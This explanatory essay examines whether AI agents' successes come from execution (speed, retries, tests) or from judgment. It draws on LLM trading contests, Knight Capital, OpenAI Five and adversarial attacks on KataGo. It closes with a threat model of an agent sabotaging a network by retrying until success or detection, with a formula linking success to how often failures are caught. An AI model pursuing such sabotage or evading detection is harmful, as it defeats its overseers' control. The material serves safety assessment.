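High-frequency trading firms use computers to buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. Many rent space for their machines inside an exchange's data centre, an arrangement called *colocation*, so that their orders have less distance to travel. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2019), in *Risk and return in high-frequency trading*, found that differences in the firms' relative speed account for large differences in their trading performance. Firms that moved up the speed ranking after a colocation upgrade then performed better.

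The upgrades are better evidence than a comparison of fast firms with slow ones, because the firms with the best equipment may also employ the best researchers. An upgrade changes a firm's speed while most of its staff stay the same. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a firm may improve its trading rules in the same months that it upgrades its connection.

Speed helped the firms use short-lived information and manage risk. A market maker, for example, posts prices at which it will buy and sell, and it loses money if it can't withdraw an outdated price.

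Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured races between trading firms. A race starts when a posted price becomes out of date. Some firms send orders to trade at the old price, while the firm that posted it tries to cancel. Ordinary market data include only the successful order, so they can't be used to identify races. The researchers used London Stock Exchange messages that also include failed attempts. The sample contained 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

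Each of the hundred largest companies' shares had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about 20% of trading volume. The average race was worth only about half a *tick*, the smallest amount by which a price can change. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races add up to about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, but they extrapolated from 43 days on one exchange, so the figure is only rough.

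In a race, several firms try to make the same trade, and the winner arrives a few microseconds before the others. Races are therefore close to a comparison of equal choices with unequal execution. Writing a program that recognises the opportunity takes judgment, but six firms accounted for more than 80% of all wins and losses in the races, so the regular contestants all seem to have had such programs.

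### When it rained between Chicago and New York

In *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, Shkilko and Sokolov (2020) studied what happened when the fastest traders briefly lost their speed advantage. In 2011 and 2012, traders sent information between Chicago and New York by fibre-optic cable or by microwave. Microwave was about 30% faster, but only a small group of firms had access to it. Heavy rain or snow disrupts microwaves but not cables, so these firms temporarily lost their lead.

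Rain in Ohio makes a good natural experiment because firms can't control when it happens, whereas they choose when to buy faster equipment. The rain also has little effect on what most shares are worth.

During the disruptions, trading costs and *adverse selection* both fell. Adverse selection is the loss that traders suffer when they deal with someone who has newer information. A firm that offers a share at $100.00 loses two cents if a faster firm buys it after learning that the price should be $100.02. Firms that expect such losses offer everyone slightly worse prices. The fall in adverse selection suggests that part of the fast firms' income had come from acting on new information first.

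The experiment provides much less evidence about the fast firms' judgment. A firm might have recognised that its link was down and stopped trading until the rain passed, which would have been a good decision, or it might have kept following its usual rules and lost money. Other traders' costs would have fallen in both cases. A researcher would need each firm's trades and profits in wet and dry weather to tell the two cases apart.

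A storm also gives a firm no time to develop a new strategy, much like a speed cap on a finished game agent. Shkilko and Sokolov found similar effects, along with larger gains from trade, when speed differences disappeared for the long term. Firms had time to adapt in that case, but these results also describe the whole market, not the quality of any firm's choices.

### Language models with $10,000 each

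Agents built on language models are far too slow for such races. Alpha Arena, a contest that the AI start-up Nof1 launched in October 2025, prompted each model for a decision every two to three minutes, an interval roughly 15 million times as long as a race in London. The models could trade day and night without getting tired, but they had no speed advantage to hide bad choices.

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season. Six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and let traders borrow to enlarge their bets. The models all had the same instructions and numerical market data, with no news. They decided what to buy or sell, how much to bet and how much to borrow.

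The contest ended on 3 November, after 17 days. Qwen3-Max gained 22% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 31%, Grok 4 lost 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 57% and GPT-5 lost 63%. Together, the six lost about 28% of their money.

The trade counts in Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) and the fees in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* allow a rough split for two of the models:

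| | Qwen3-Max | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Final result | +$2,232 | −$5,671 |
| Trades | 43 | 238 |
| Fees | $1,654 | $1,331 |
| Fees per trade | $38 | $6 |
| Result before fees | +$3,886 | −$4,340 |

Fees account for less than a quarter of Gemini's loss, and it would have lost 43% of its money without them. Commentators often blamed the losses on overtrading, and Gemini did trade far more than Qwen, but Qwen paid more in fees because its bets were much larger.

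Fees had been a bigger problem before the contest. In test runs, the models took many small, quick profits that fees wiped out. In response, Nof1 told them to make fewer, larger trades and to write an exit plan for each one, so their restraint in the contest came partly from Nof1's judgment.

The models could follow a plan patiently. Claude bought bitcoin at about $108,000 with a target of $111,000, and kept the position through 443 consecutive evaluations over almost 16 hours, until the price reached the target and the system sold automatically. Yet Claude finished the season with a large loss. Some models also made mistakes in execution, such as misreading or contradicting their own exit plans, and several read a list of prices in the wrong order even though the instructions explained the order. That error can make a falling price look like a rising one, so a terrible trade may follow from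 sensible reasoning.

All six models made money on 25% to 30% of their trades. Their overall profit also depends on the size of their wins and losses, so the win rate alone doesn't show how well they traded. A trader whose average win is three times the average loss breaks even at a 25% win rate.

The ranking also depended heavily on when the contest ended. On 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money, but a week later they had lost most of the gain. In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) simulated random trading in the same currencies with similar borrowing and frequency. About 10% of the random results matched the best model's result at its midpoint peak. With six independent random traders, the chance that at least one would do this well is 47%.

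### The second round

Nof1 ran another round, season 1.5, from 20 November to early December 2025. Eight models traded contracts linked to US technology shares in four parallel competitions, starting each with $10,000. One competition gave the models basic instructions, one made them trade defensively, one let them see their rivals' results, and one encouraged high borrowing.

ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only six of the 32 accounts made a profit and that the accounts overall lost about a third of their total money. Grok 4.20 had the best result, in the version where models could see their rivals. According to Sina, it gained 35% there and 12% across all four versions. Grok made 158 trades in its winning account, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions.

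Qwen had been one of the least active traders in the first season, so its trading frequency was evidently not a fixed trait. The market and the instructions had changed, and the version of the model may have changed too. Nof1 had also found that small changes in a prompt's wording could alter how a model traded. A contest can't show that a model is patient or reckless in general if a different prompt might reverse the result.

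Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said the models were good at research and choosing tools, but mistimed their trades, bet the wrong amounts and traded too often. These are mostly failures of judgment as defined here, although Sina describes them as weaknesses in execution. The models made poor decisions about when to trade and how much to risk, and the exchange carried out their orders correctly.

By late November 2026, season two had not started. Nof1 plans to let the models search the web, reason for longer and take several steps before each decision. It also plans to enter its own models.

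### How long a record has to be

A simple calculation shows how little a contest of this length can reveal about skill. Traders often measure performance with the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average yearly return above a safe interest rate, μ, divided by the typical variation in yearly returns, σ. If returns in different periods are independent, an estimate of μ from *T* years of data has a standard error of σ/√*T*. The *t*-statistic, which compares the estimate with its standard error, is then about

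*t* = μ / (σ/√*T*) = *S*√*T*,

where *S* is the Sharpe ratio. Researchers usually want *t* to be at least 2 before they rule out luck.

A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1, well above the stock market's long-run figure, needs about four years to reach *t* = 2. After two and a half weeks (0.048 years), the same trader would have *t* = 0.2. Reaching 2 in that time would take a Sharpe ratio of about 9. Comparing two traders usually takes even longer, because both records contain noise.

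Frequent trading can shorten the time needed to distinguish skill from luck. If the average profit on a trade is 5% of the typical variation between trades, 1,600 independent trades give *t* = 2. A high-frequency firm could make that many in a morning. With the same advantage per trade, the 38 trades Claude made in its first season would give *t* = 0.3. Profits from speed are therefore much easier to distinguish from luck than profits from occasional good decisions.

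Short contests do provide useful evidence about costs and risk. Gemini's fees in the first season came to 13% of its starting money, so its trades had to earn that much in 17 days to break even. GPT-5 lost 63% in the same period, which shows that it was taking enormous risks, whether or not its forecasts were good. Those risks aren't clear proof of bad judgment, because Nof1 had told the models to maximise profit in such a short contest.

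### Longer tests on past prices

Researchers can get a longer record by *backtesting* an agent, which means running it on past prices. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a framework called FINSABER to test two existing agents, FinMem and FinAgent, on more than 100 shares over two decades. Earlier studies had often tested agents on a handful of famous shares over less than a year.

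FinMem's developers reported a 62% gain from trading Tesla shares over six months in which the shares fell 20%. When FINSABER repeated the test, FinMem gained 20% with GPT-4o mini and 5% with GPT-4o. Both versions still did better than holding Tesla shares, but on Microsoft both did worse than holding the shares.

Testing on companies such as Tesla and Amazon also introduces hindsight, because they are famous partly for having done well. FINSABER instead chose shares from lists that were accurate at the time and included companies that later left the market. It then compared the agents with simply buying the shares and keeping them:

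| How FINSABER chose the shares | Strategy | Yearly return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Buy and keep | 6.7% | 0.32 |
| At random | FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 |
| At random | FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 |
| By recent gains | Buy and keep | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| By recent gains | FinAgent | 14.0% | 0.10 |
| By recent gains | FinMem | 3.6% | 0.03 |

FinAgent had the highest return in one comparison, but its Sharpe ratio was much lower than that of a buy-and-hold strategy. A few large gains may have raised its average. Li and colleagues found that the agents were too cautious when the market rose and too aggressive when it fell. Faster orders would not have fixed this fault in judgment.

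These agents used models from 2024, so their results say little about what current models can do.

### When the model remembers the prices

A language model may be tested on a period that its training data describe. If the data mention that shares crashed in March 2020, the model can sell in February without having predicted anything. Hiding the date doesn't necessarily prevent this, because the model may recognise the period from its price patterns or news events.

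Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a model's memory by asking GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any market data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, and it got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

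An agent backtested on data from before its model's training cutoff may remember what the market did, which should help it. This makes a good result weak evidence of skill and a bad result stronger evidence of its absence. Most of the two decades FINSABER covers fall before its models' training cutoffs, and the agents still usually did worse than a buy-and-hold strategy.

A backtest can also give an agent future information through careless timing. Many backtests match news to prices by date, so an agent that trades at the 4 p.m. closing price may already have seen a headline from 4:05 p.m. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines by date, but lost 0.07% per trade when the test used actual publication times and the next opening price. Matching by date gave the rule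 an impossible speed advantage by letting it trade on news before publication.

### Good at following rules, no better than chance at picking shares

Wang's own benchmark shows models each headline only after its publication time. Six models made 91 runs through three periods of the US stock market: the crash and recovery of 2020, the decline of 2022 and the rise of 2026. They made decisions once every five trading days and bought at the next opening price, so reacting quickly gave them no advantage.

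To split each return, Wang used a standard type of model:

*r* = α + β*m* + *s* + noise.

*r* is the account's return and *m* is the market's, both minus a safe interest rate. β measures how strongly the account moves with the market, and *s* is the return from favouring certain kinds of shares, such as fast-growing companies or recent winners. α (alpha) is the remaining return, which might come from picking good shares. An account that keeps half its money in a market fund and half in cash gains about 6% when the market rises 12%, but its alpha is zero.

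In 2022, all six models lost less on average than a fund that tracks the market, but they held only about 44% of their money in shares, so their smaller losses are weak evidence of skill. They also held a lot of cash in the other two periods, when the market rose. In the typical run, exposure to the market and to particular kinds of shares accounted for 78% of the return.

No run had a statistically significant alpha. This is weak evidence about any single run, because an agent needed an alpha of about 14% a year to pass the test. The average alpha over all runs was −2.3% a year, with an uncertainty range from −4.7% to 0.1%, which makes a large hidden skill unlikely.

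Wang also used a test that depends less on the market's overall direction. For each of the 9,101 purchases and sales, the test compared the agent's result with what it would have been for a random share from the same industry on the same day. On average, the agents' runs ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions, compared with the 50th expected from agents with no skill. The shares the agents sold beat the market by 0.32% over the next five days. Scoring thousands of choices gives more information than 91 final balances, although choices made on the same day aren't fully independent.

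The agents were no better at choosing how much to hold in shares during the 2020 crash. On average, they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14% at its lowest point and 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. But they were good at following instructions. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of its money in cash in uncertain markets, its average holding of shares fell by 30 percentage points and its largest loss from a peak fell by 9 points.

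This is the closest that the trading studies come to showing reliable execution with weak judgment. However, the six models were small or mid-size, and a stronger one might choose better. *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine frontier models on a related task. The models wrote trading strategies for Chinese shares using feedback from 2022 and 2023, then had to commit to one strategy for 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but no model did better than investing the same amount in every share. The test covered only one year in one market, but it suggests that Wang's result isn't due only to weaker models.

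### Thousands of live accounts

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production (2026)* describes the largest live record of 2026, with far more accounts than Alpha Arena. Users funded 3,505 accounts with real money between February and March, and a Qwen3 model managed each one, trading 12 *memecoins*, which are highly speculative cryptocurrencies. In 21 days, the system called the model 7.5 million times, or about once every 14 minutes per account. The trading showed no ability to predict which way prices would move.

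Having so many accounts makes a record of behaviour much more reliable, but it can't replace years of data, because all of them used the same model in the same small market over the same three weeks. One unusual fortnight could affect nearly every account. A successor system ran from June to August, mostly with imaginary money. It lost money overall and did worse than ordinary retail traders.

Other live tests had similar results. *LiveOption* (2026) reports negative typical returns in every options-trading task. In a currency-trading test by HKU Business School, results ranged from a 9.9% gain for Qwen to a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek, and models that traded more often were not necessarily more profitable. ThinkAdvisor cites the blog Flat Circle's comparison of 11 trading contests. Each contest had at least one profitable model, but the middle-ranked model made money in only two.

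Live tests can't leak future data, but nobody can rerun them. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) adds that the same model can make drastically different trades in two runs on the same data. *LiveMACE* (2026) partly solves these problems by running several versions of an agent in the same live market, with tools, memory or other components added to a common design. Enough repeated runs could show which component helps.

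A trader with good judgment can still earn poor returns, because good returns depend on knowing something that market prices don't already reflect. In the last quarter of 2025, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of company earnings estimates 68% of the time in a benchmark by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha. But a correct forecast earns nothing if other investors have already made it. Most professional fund managers also fail to beat the market, and few people would conclude that they all reason badly.

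The public record may also be biased towards failure. Alexander Izydorczyk, who used to lead data science at the hedge fund Coatue, says no AI trading program he tracks has shown a lasting advantage. But he expects the owners of a successful one would keep quiet about it, since publicity would attract competitors. Public contests are therefore evidence that simply giving a general-purpose model some money doesn't work, but weaker evidence that no AI agent trades well.

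### Knight Capital and the wrong instructions

In August 2012, automated trading at Knight Capital, a US firm, malfunctioned, and its speed made the failure much worse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission explained the causes in an October 2013 order.

Knight was installing new code on eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had activated a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician missed one server. On 1 August, customers' orders arrived with the switch turned on, and that server ran Power Peg.

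Power Peg divided a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had filled the total. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares and had not retested Power Peg. Without a working count, it kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, while handling 212 small customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight lost over $460 million.

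Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but staff did not act on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which caused Power Peg to run on those servers too.

By Perold's measure, almost all of the loss was implementation shortfall, because Knight had only meant to fill 212 small orders. Whether this counts as a failure of execution depends on the level being described, as with the layers of a war-game agent. It was one for the firm, but the software quickly and accurately carried out the instructions it was given, which were wrong.

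The case resembles an agent's error in that fast, accurate actions served a bad purpose and nothing made them stop. But Power Peg followed a fixed rule and could not consider whether to continue. People made the errors of judgment, from leaving dangerous old code in place to removing the good code in a panic. A language-model agent in the same position could have compared its growing holdings with the 212 orders and noticed that something was wrong. Continuing to trade after seeing the mismatch would have been a failure of its own judgment.

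AlphaStar could use its speed to recover in battle, but Knight's system lost money faster than people could work out the cause, at an average of about $10 million a minute. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the account to any automatic control that would stop the orders. Such a control could have stopped a misguided agent as well as a faulty program, before anyone knew which was responsible.

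## Tests of whether measured judgment predicts later failure

Suppose a speed cap or a component swap has shown that an agent relies heavily on its execution. It seems to follow that the agent will fail once that advantage ends. To test this prediction, an evaluator has to say in advance which failure to expect, because nearly every agent scores lower when conditions get harder. An execution advantage can end in at least five ways:

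| What changes | Failure to expect from an agent with weak judgment |
|---|---|
| Rivals become equally fast | It keeps making moves that paid off only because it was first |
| Attempts become costly or irreversible | It acts before it has gathered enough information |
| The checker disappears | It submits wrong answers, or stops too early or too late |
| The rules change | It keeps following a plan that no longer works |
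| Opponents study the agent | It falls for the same trick again and again |

Opponents who study an agent can steer a contest away from situations where speed and precision matter, even though the agent is as fast as before.

Speed caps during and after training removed an advantage in speed, as did the rain that cut off the fastest traders' microwave links. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests a change of rules. Its agents learned simplified poker and other small games by playing against themselves, and an adversary then removed some of their actions. Within one family of poker games, the adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. The agents did not recover with further training.

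Even a perfect poker player would lose something if they could no longer raise at the crucial moment, so some of this apparent brittleness comes from the rule change rather than from poor judgment. Further training can't recover that part of the loss. A fairer measure would compare the agents with the best possible play under the new rules, which a computer can work out for games this small.

### The teams that refused to fight

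OpenAI Five, a team of AI agents that played Dota 2, beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 on 13 April 2019. Five days later, OpenAI let anyone play against the agents online in a four-day event called Arena. OpenAI had written beforehand that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-on-one bot, and that it didn't know how far this was true of OpenAI Five.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%, against 3,193 teams. That rate is slightly inflated because people abandoned 3,140 of those games, sometimes before play had begun. OpenAI Five won 99.0% of the rest.

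Only 29 teams won a game. GamesBeat reports that the first human win came after 459 games, and that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one team won ten games and three others won three in a row. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* adds that the ten wins were consecutive and that the team used split-pushing every time, which means attacking buildings in different parts of the map instead of meeting the other team in one big fight.

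A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row about once in a thousand tries, so this team probably had much better than even odds against a system that had just beaten the world champions. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out that OpenAI had switched off learning for the event. This helped because every team met the same version and could repeat whatever had worked.

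Split-pushing makes sense given how OpenAI Five played. Berner and colleagues describe early versions that sought large group fights and fell far behind if the enemy avoided them. The final version gathered resources when it was losing but still relied heavily on group battles, where an average reaction time of 217 milliseconds and perfect coordination should also help most. By refusing to fight, the split-pushing team probably removed part of that execution advantage without anyone imposing a cap on it.

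The fault may have been in narrow training rather than in judgment. OpenAI Five trained against its latest version in 80% of games and against older versions in the rest. Opponents that often fight in groups provide little practice against people who avoid group fights. The one-on-one bot had shown a similar weakness in 2017, when visitors to a tournament played more than 1,000 games against it, trying to win by any means possible. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* sorts the successful tricks into three kinds. In one, the player repeatedly lured the small computer-controlled soldiers into a chase until dozens of them were following. OpenAI thought the bot played poorly in situations very different from those it had encountered before.

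Narrow training can cause bad judgment, so an agent may have both, but the two lead to different predictions. If an agent only lacks experience, some practice against split-pushing should fix the problem and help against similar strategies too. If it learns to beat split-pushing but then loses to a slight variation, its judgment is also weak. The ten losses don't distinguish between these cases for OpenAI Five, because it could not learn from one game to the next.

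### A weak player that beats KataGo

Researchers have run something close to that practice test on KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and can capture groups of them by surrounding them. KataGo learned by playing against itself and, like AlphaGo Zero, combines a neural network with search. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move.

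Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a simple rule and trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. The new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware, the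 attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

The attacker is so bad at Go that it loses to amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

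Without search, KataGo's network is about as strong as one of Europe's hundred best Go players. That result would have impressed an evaluator who used it to measure the network's unaided judgment, yet the attacker won all 1,048 of its games against a version without search. The network's judgment was excellent on average but had a gap, which is a problem for anyone hoping to predict failures from an average. Because Go doesn't reward fast hands or precise clicks, this isn't a case of execution hiding poor judgment.

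Some games allow a more direct check on each choice. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play, which beats strong opponents, from perfect play, which picks a best move in every position. It compares agents with exact solutions of two simpler games, Connect Four and Chomp. Nobody has solved full-size Go, but *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 solved problems about whether particular groups of stones survive. Testing agents on positions like these could reveal weaknesses before an opponent does, but only in the kinds of position that someone thinks to include.

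### Defences that work until somebody attacks again

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a later version of KataGo, even when that version used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

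Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. For each one, they trained an attacker against the defended program:

| Defence | Games the attacker won at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| KataGo's practice from attack positions, as of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker, then a defender | 42% |
| A different type of neural network, a vision transformer | 78% |

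The attackers had different amounts of training, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. All three won with some version of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found a new trick. KataGo gave away two stones for nothing, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

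The defences made attacks harder. In the nine-round experiment, the final defender lost only a few percent of games to attackers it had trained against. A separately trained attacker won 81% of games against it at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096 visits.

Narrow training explains part of the weakness. In *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer suggests that a simple rule for judging such groups works in more than 99.9% of cases, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a correct one. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play also contributes, because a program whose only opponent evaluates positions exactly as it does may never explore the ones that would expose its mistake.

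But lack of practice can't fully explain the failure, because KataGo got the practice and still failed on new variations. These variations look only slightly different to humans, who can easily learn to defend against all of them. KataGo's failure was therefore also one of judgment, because it had learned particular positions without learning the idea that connects them.

It is unclear how vulnerable KataGo is now, and only a new attack on the current networks would settle the question. KataGo's training page announces a strong new network in March 2026 but doesn't claim that it resists the ring attack. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that a transformer version released later in 2026 is even stronger and misreads complicated fights less often. Greater strength is weak evidence that the vulnerability is fixed, since KataGo was already superhuman when the attacks began, and the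 vision transformer had the same weakness.

A much-publicised human victory over KataGo doesn't show whether the ring attack still works, because the human won the deciding game through a calm contest over territory. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin received two extra stones and five hours, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Shin planned to avoid fights and take secure territory, a little like the split-pushers. The result was a surprise even with this handicap, because KataGo had easily beaten professionals in earlier two-stone games and people in the Go world thought Shin would do well to win once. KataGo's lead over the best human may therefore be smaller than they believed.

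### Making a forecast that could turn out wrong

None of the studies above used a capped, swapped or single-attempt score to predict how an agent would perform under new conditions and then checked the prediction. The claim that measured judgment predicts later failure therefore rests on analogy and separate cases. Before Arena, Irpan fully expected somebody to find a trick strategy that OpenAI Five would handle badly, while allowing that the agent might be too good for this. Somebody did find one, but Irpan had based this informal forecast on general knowledge of such agents, not on a measurement of OpenAI Five's judgment.

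An evaluator could test the claim properly in five steps:

1. List the agent's execution advantages and say which of them the new setting will remove.
2. Measure its score with and without each advantage, and without all of them together.
3. Write down the predicted drop and the expected kind of failure, along with a second forecast based on the headline score alone.
4. Test the agent in the new setting.
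5. Compare the errors of the two forecasts.

Take an invented coding agent that repairs billing software. Its headline score is 80%, earned with 20 attempts per task and a set of tests to check each repair. Its owner wants to use it on a live system where every change takes effect at once and nobody has written tests. The evaluator first measures the agent on the original tasks under four conditions:

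| | Tests available | No tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 attempts | 80% | 50% |
| One attempt | 55% | 45% |

Removing the extra attempts lowers the score by 25 points, and removing the tests lowers it by 30. Subtracting both would give a forecast of 25%, which is much too low, so the evaluator should use the measured 45%. The two losses overlap because extra attempts are of little use without tests to choose among them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on language-model agents and gives a related warning that strong performance on separate sub-tasks doesn't reliably lead to success on the whole task.

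The rival forecast should include the drop in score that most people would expect, because predicting 80% again would be too easy to beat. If earlier agents lost an average of 20 points when they moved to live systems, a fair forecast from the headline score is 60%.

The evaluator then gives the agent 200 new repairs on a realistic copy of the live system, with one irreversible attempt at each and no tests. The agent gets 96 right, or 48%. The forecast from the split is off by 3 points, and the one from the headline score is off by 12. With 200 tasks, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the 12-point error.

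The evaluator had also predicted that the agent would make changes before reading enough of the code. Checking this requires examining the 104 failures. If most of them came from missing information about the company's tax rules, the evaluator forecast the right number but the wrong cause, and the forecast may fail in the next setting.

To show that the method works, the evaluator would need to repeat it with perhaps a dozen agents and check whether the split gives a smaller average error. If every agent loses about the same number of points when its advantages are removed, subtracting a flat amount from the headline score would work just as well and take much less work. As with speed caps, the evaluator should also report whether the agents had practised under the new conditions.

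This procedure works poorly when opponents study the agent. KataGo didn't fail because it lost speed or attempts, and removing its search would not have predicted the failure. For such opponents, an evaluator has to pay somebody to attack the agent and report how much effort the attack took. The ring attacker needed about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo did. A defence that raised the figure to 1,000% would be valuable even if attacks remained possible.

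### The case against measuring the split

The computer scientist Rich Sutton makes an influential argument against discounting brute force in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that general methods that make use of computation win in the long run, by a large margin. Researchers usually work as if the available computation were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system, and it often brings quick gains. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over slightly longer than a typical project, methods that can use more of it overtake the hand-built ones.

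Sutton recalls, as one of his examples, that most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and that they were dismayed when deep search beat Kasparov and dismissed the result as brute force. Nielsen, in notes on Sutton's essay, names search and learning as the methods that keep winning. An evaluator who marks an agent down for needing thousands of attempts may be repeating the chess researchers' mistake. The ten thousand agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem are a good recent example supporting Sutton's view.

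Sutton is probably right about which methods to invest in over decades of research, as computation becomes more plentiful. But an evaluator needs to know whether a particular agent will cope next month without its tests, when attempts become scarce. More computation can't undo a payment that an agent has sent to the wrong account. The agent can use the extra computation to think longer before paying, but searching before committing counts as judgment, so an evaluator who removes only the extra attempts would still give the agent credit for it. More search also has limits, since giving KataGo thousands of times more reduced the ring attacker's success but didn't prevent it.

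Sutton's argument gives developers choosing a research programme a reason not to penalise search or learning just because they look unintelligent. It is still worth measuring judgment separately from execution when a finished agent will soon have fewer attempts or no checker.

A second objection is that the advantage may never end. A company with fast, reliable tests may keep them for as long as it uses the agent. OpenAI Five's weakness made no difference in about 99% of its public games. If a firm sees a 10% chance of losing its tests, and the agent's poor judgment would then cost it $20,000, the expected loss is $2,000, so it shouldn't spend $10,000 on measuring the split. The calculation changes if one failure could be disastrous, or if opponents can choose when to exploit the weakness, as in Go, where the ring is rare in ordinary play but an attacker can aim for it in every game.

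Judgment may also improve before the advantage ends. The reversal at AtCoder took a year, so a finding that agents plan badly can be out of date by the time anyone acts on it. This is a reason to repeat the measurement for each new model and to rely less on old results when the new setting is far off. A known weakness may still remain, however, because average skill can rise without fixing it, as happened with KataGo between 2022 and 2024.

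These objections have different consequences when a safety assessment relies on an agent being weak at planning. Suppose a developer argues that an agent could not sabotage a computer network because it chooses bad plans. The agent would still have its speed, stamina and many attempts during the sabotage, so the assessment has to consider whether poor planning would prevent success even with all its advantages.

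Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that a failed attempt leads someone to catch and stop the agent. If the agent can keep trying until it succeeds or gets caught, and these chances stay the same, it succeeds with probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

If an agent can retry until a plan works or people catch a failure, even a poor planner can be likely to succeed. An agent whose plans work 5% of the time has a 21% chance of eventually succeeding if people catch 20% of its failures, and an 84% chance if they catch only 1%. An agent whose plans work half the time has an 83% chance if people catch 20% of its failures. Poor planning therefore offers little protection when failures go unnoticed, so the assessment needs evidence about detection as well as planning.

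Relying on an agent's weak planning for safety gets riskier over time, because judgment is improving rapidly and, by Sutton's argument, attempts will get cheaper. The developer would have to repeat the assessment whenever the model, its tools, its memory or its time to think changes, since better memory alone greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. A low planning score from a restricted test can't support a claim of safety if the agent will work without those restrictions.
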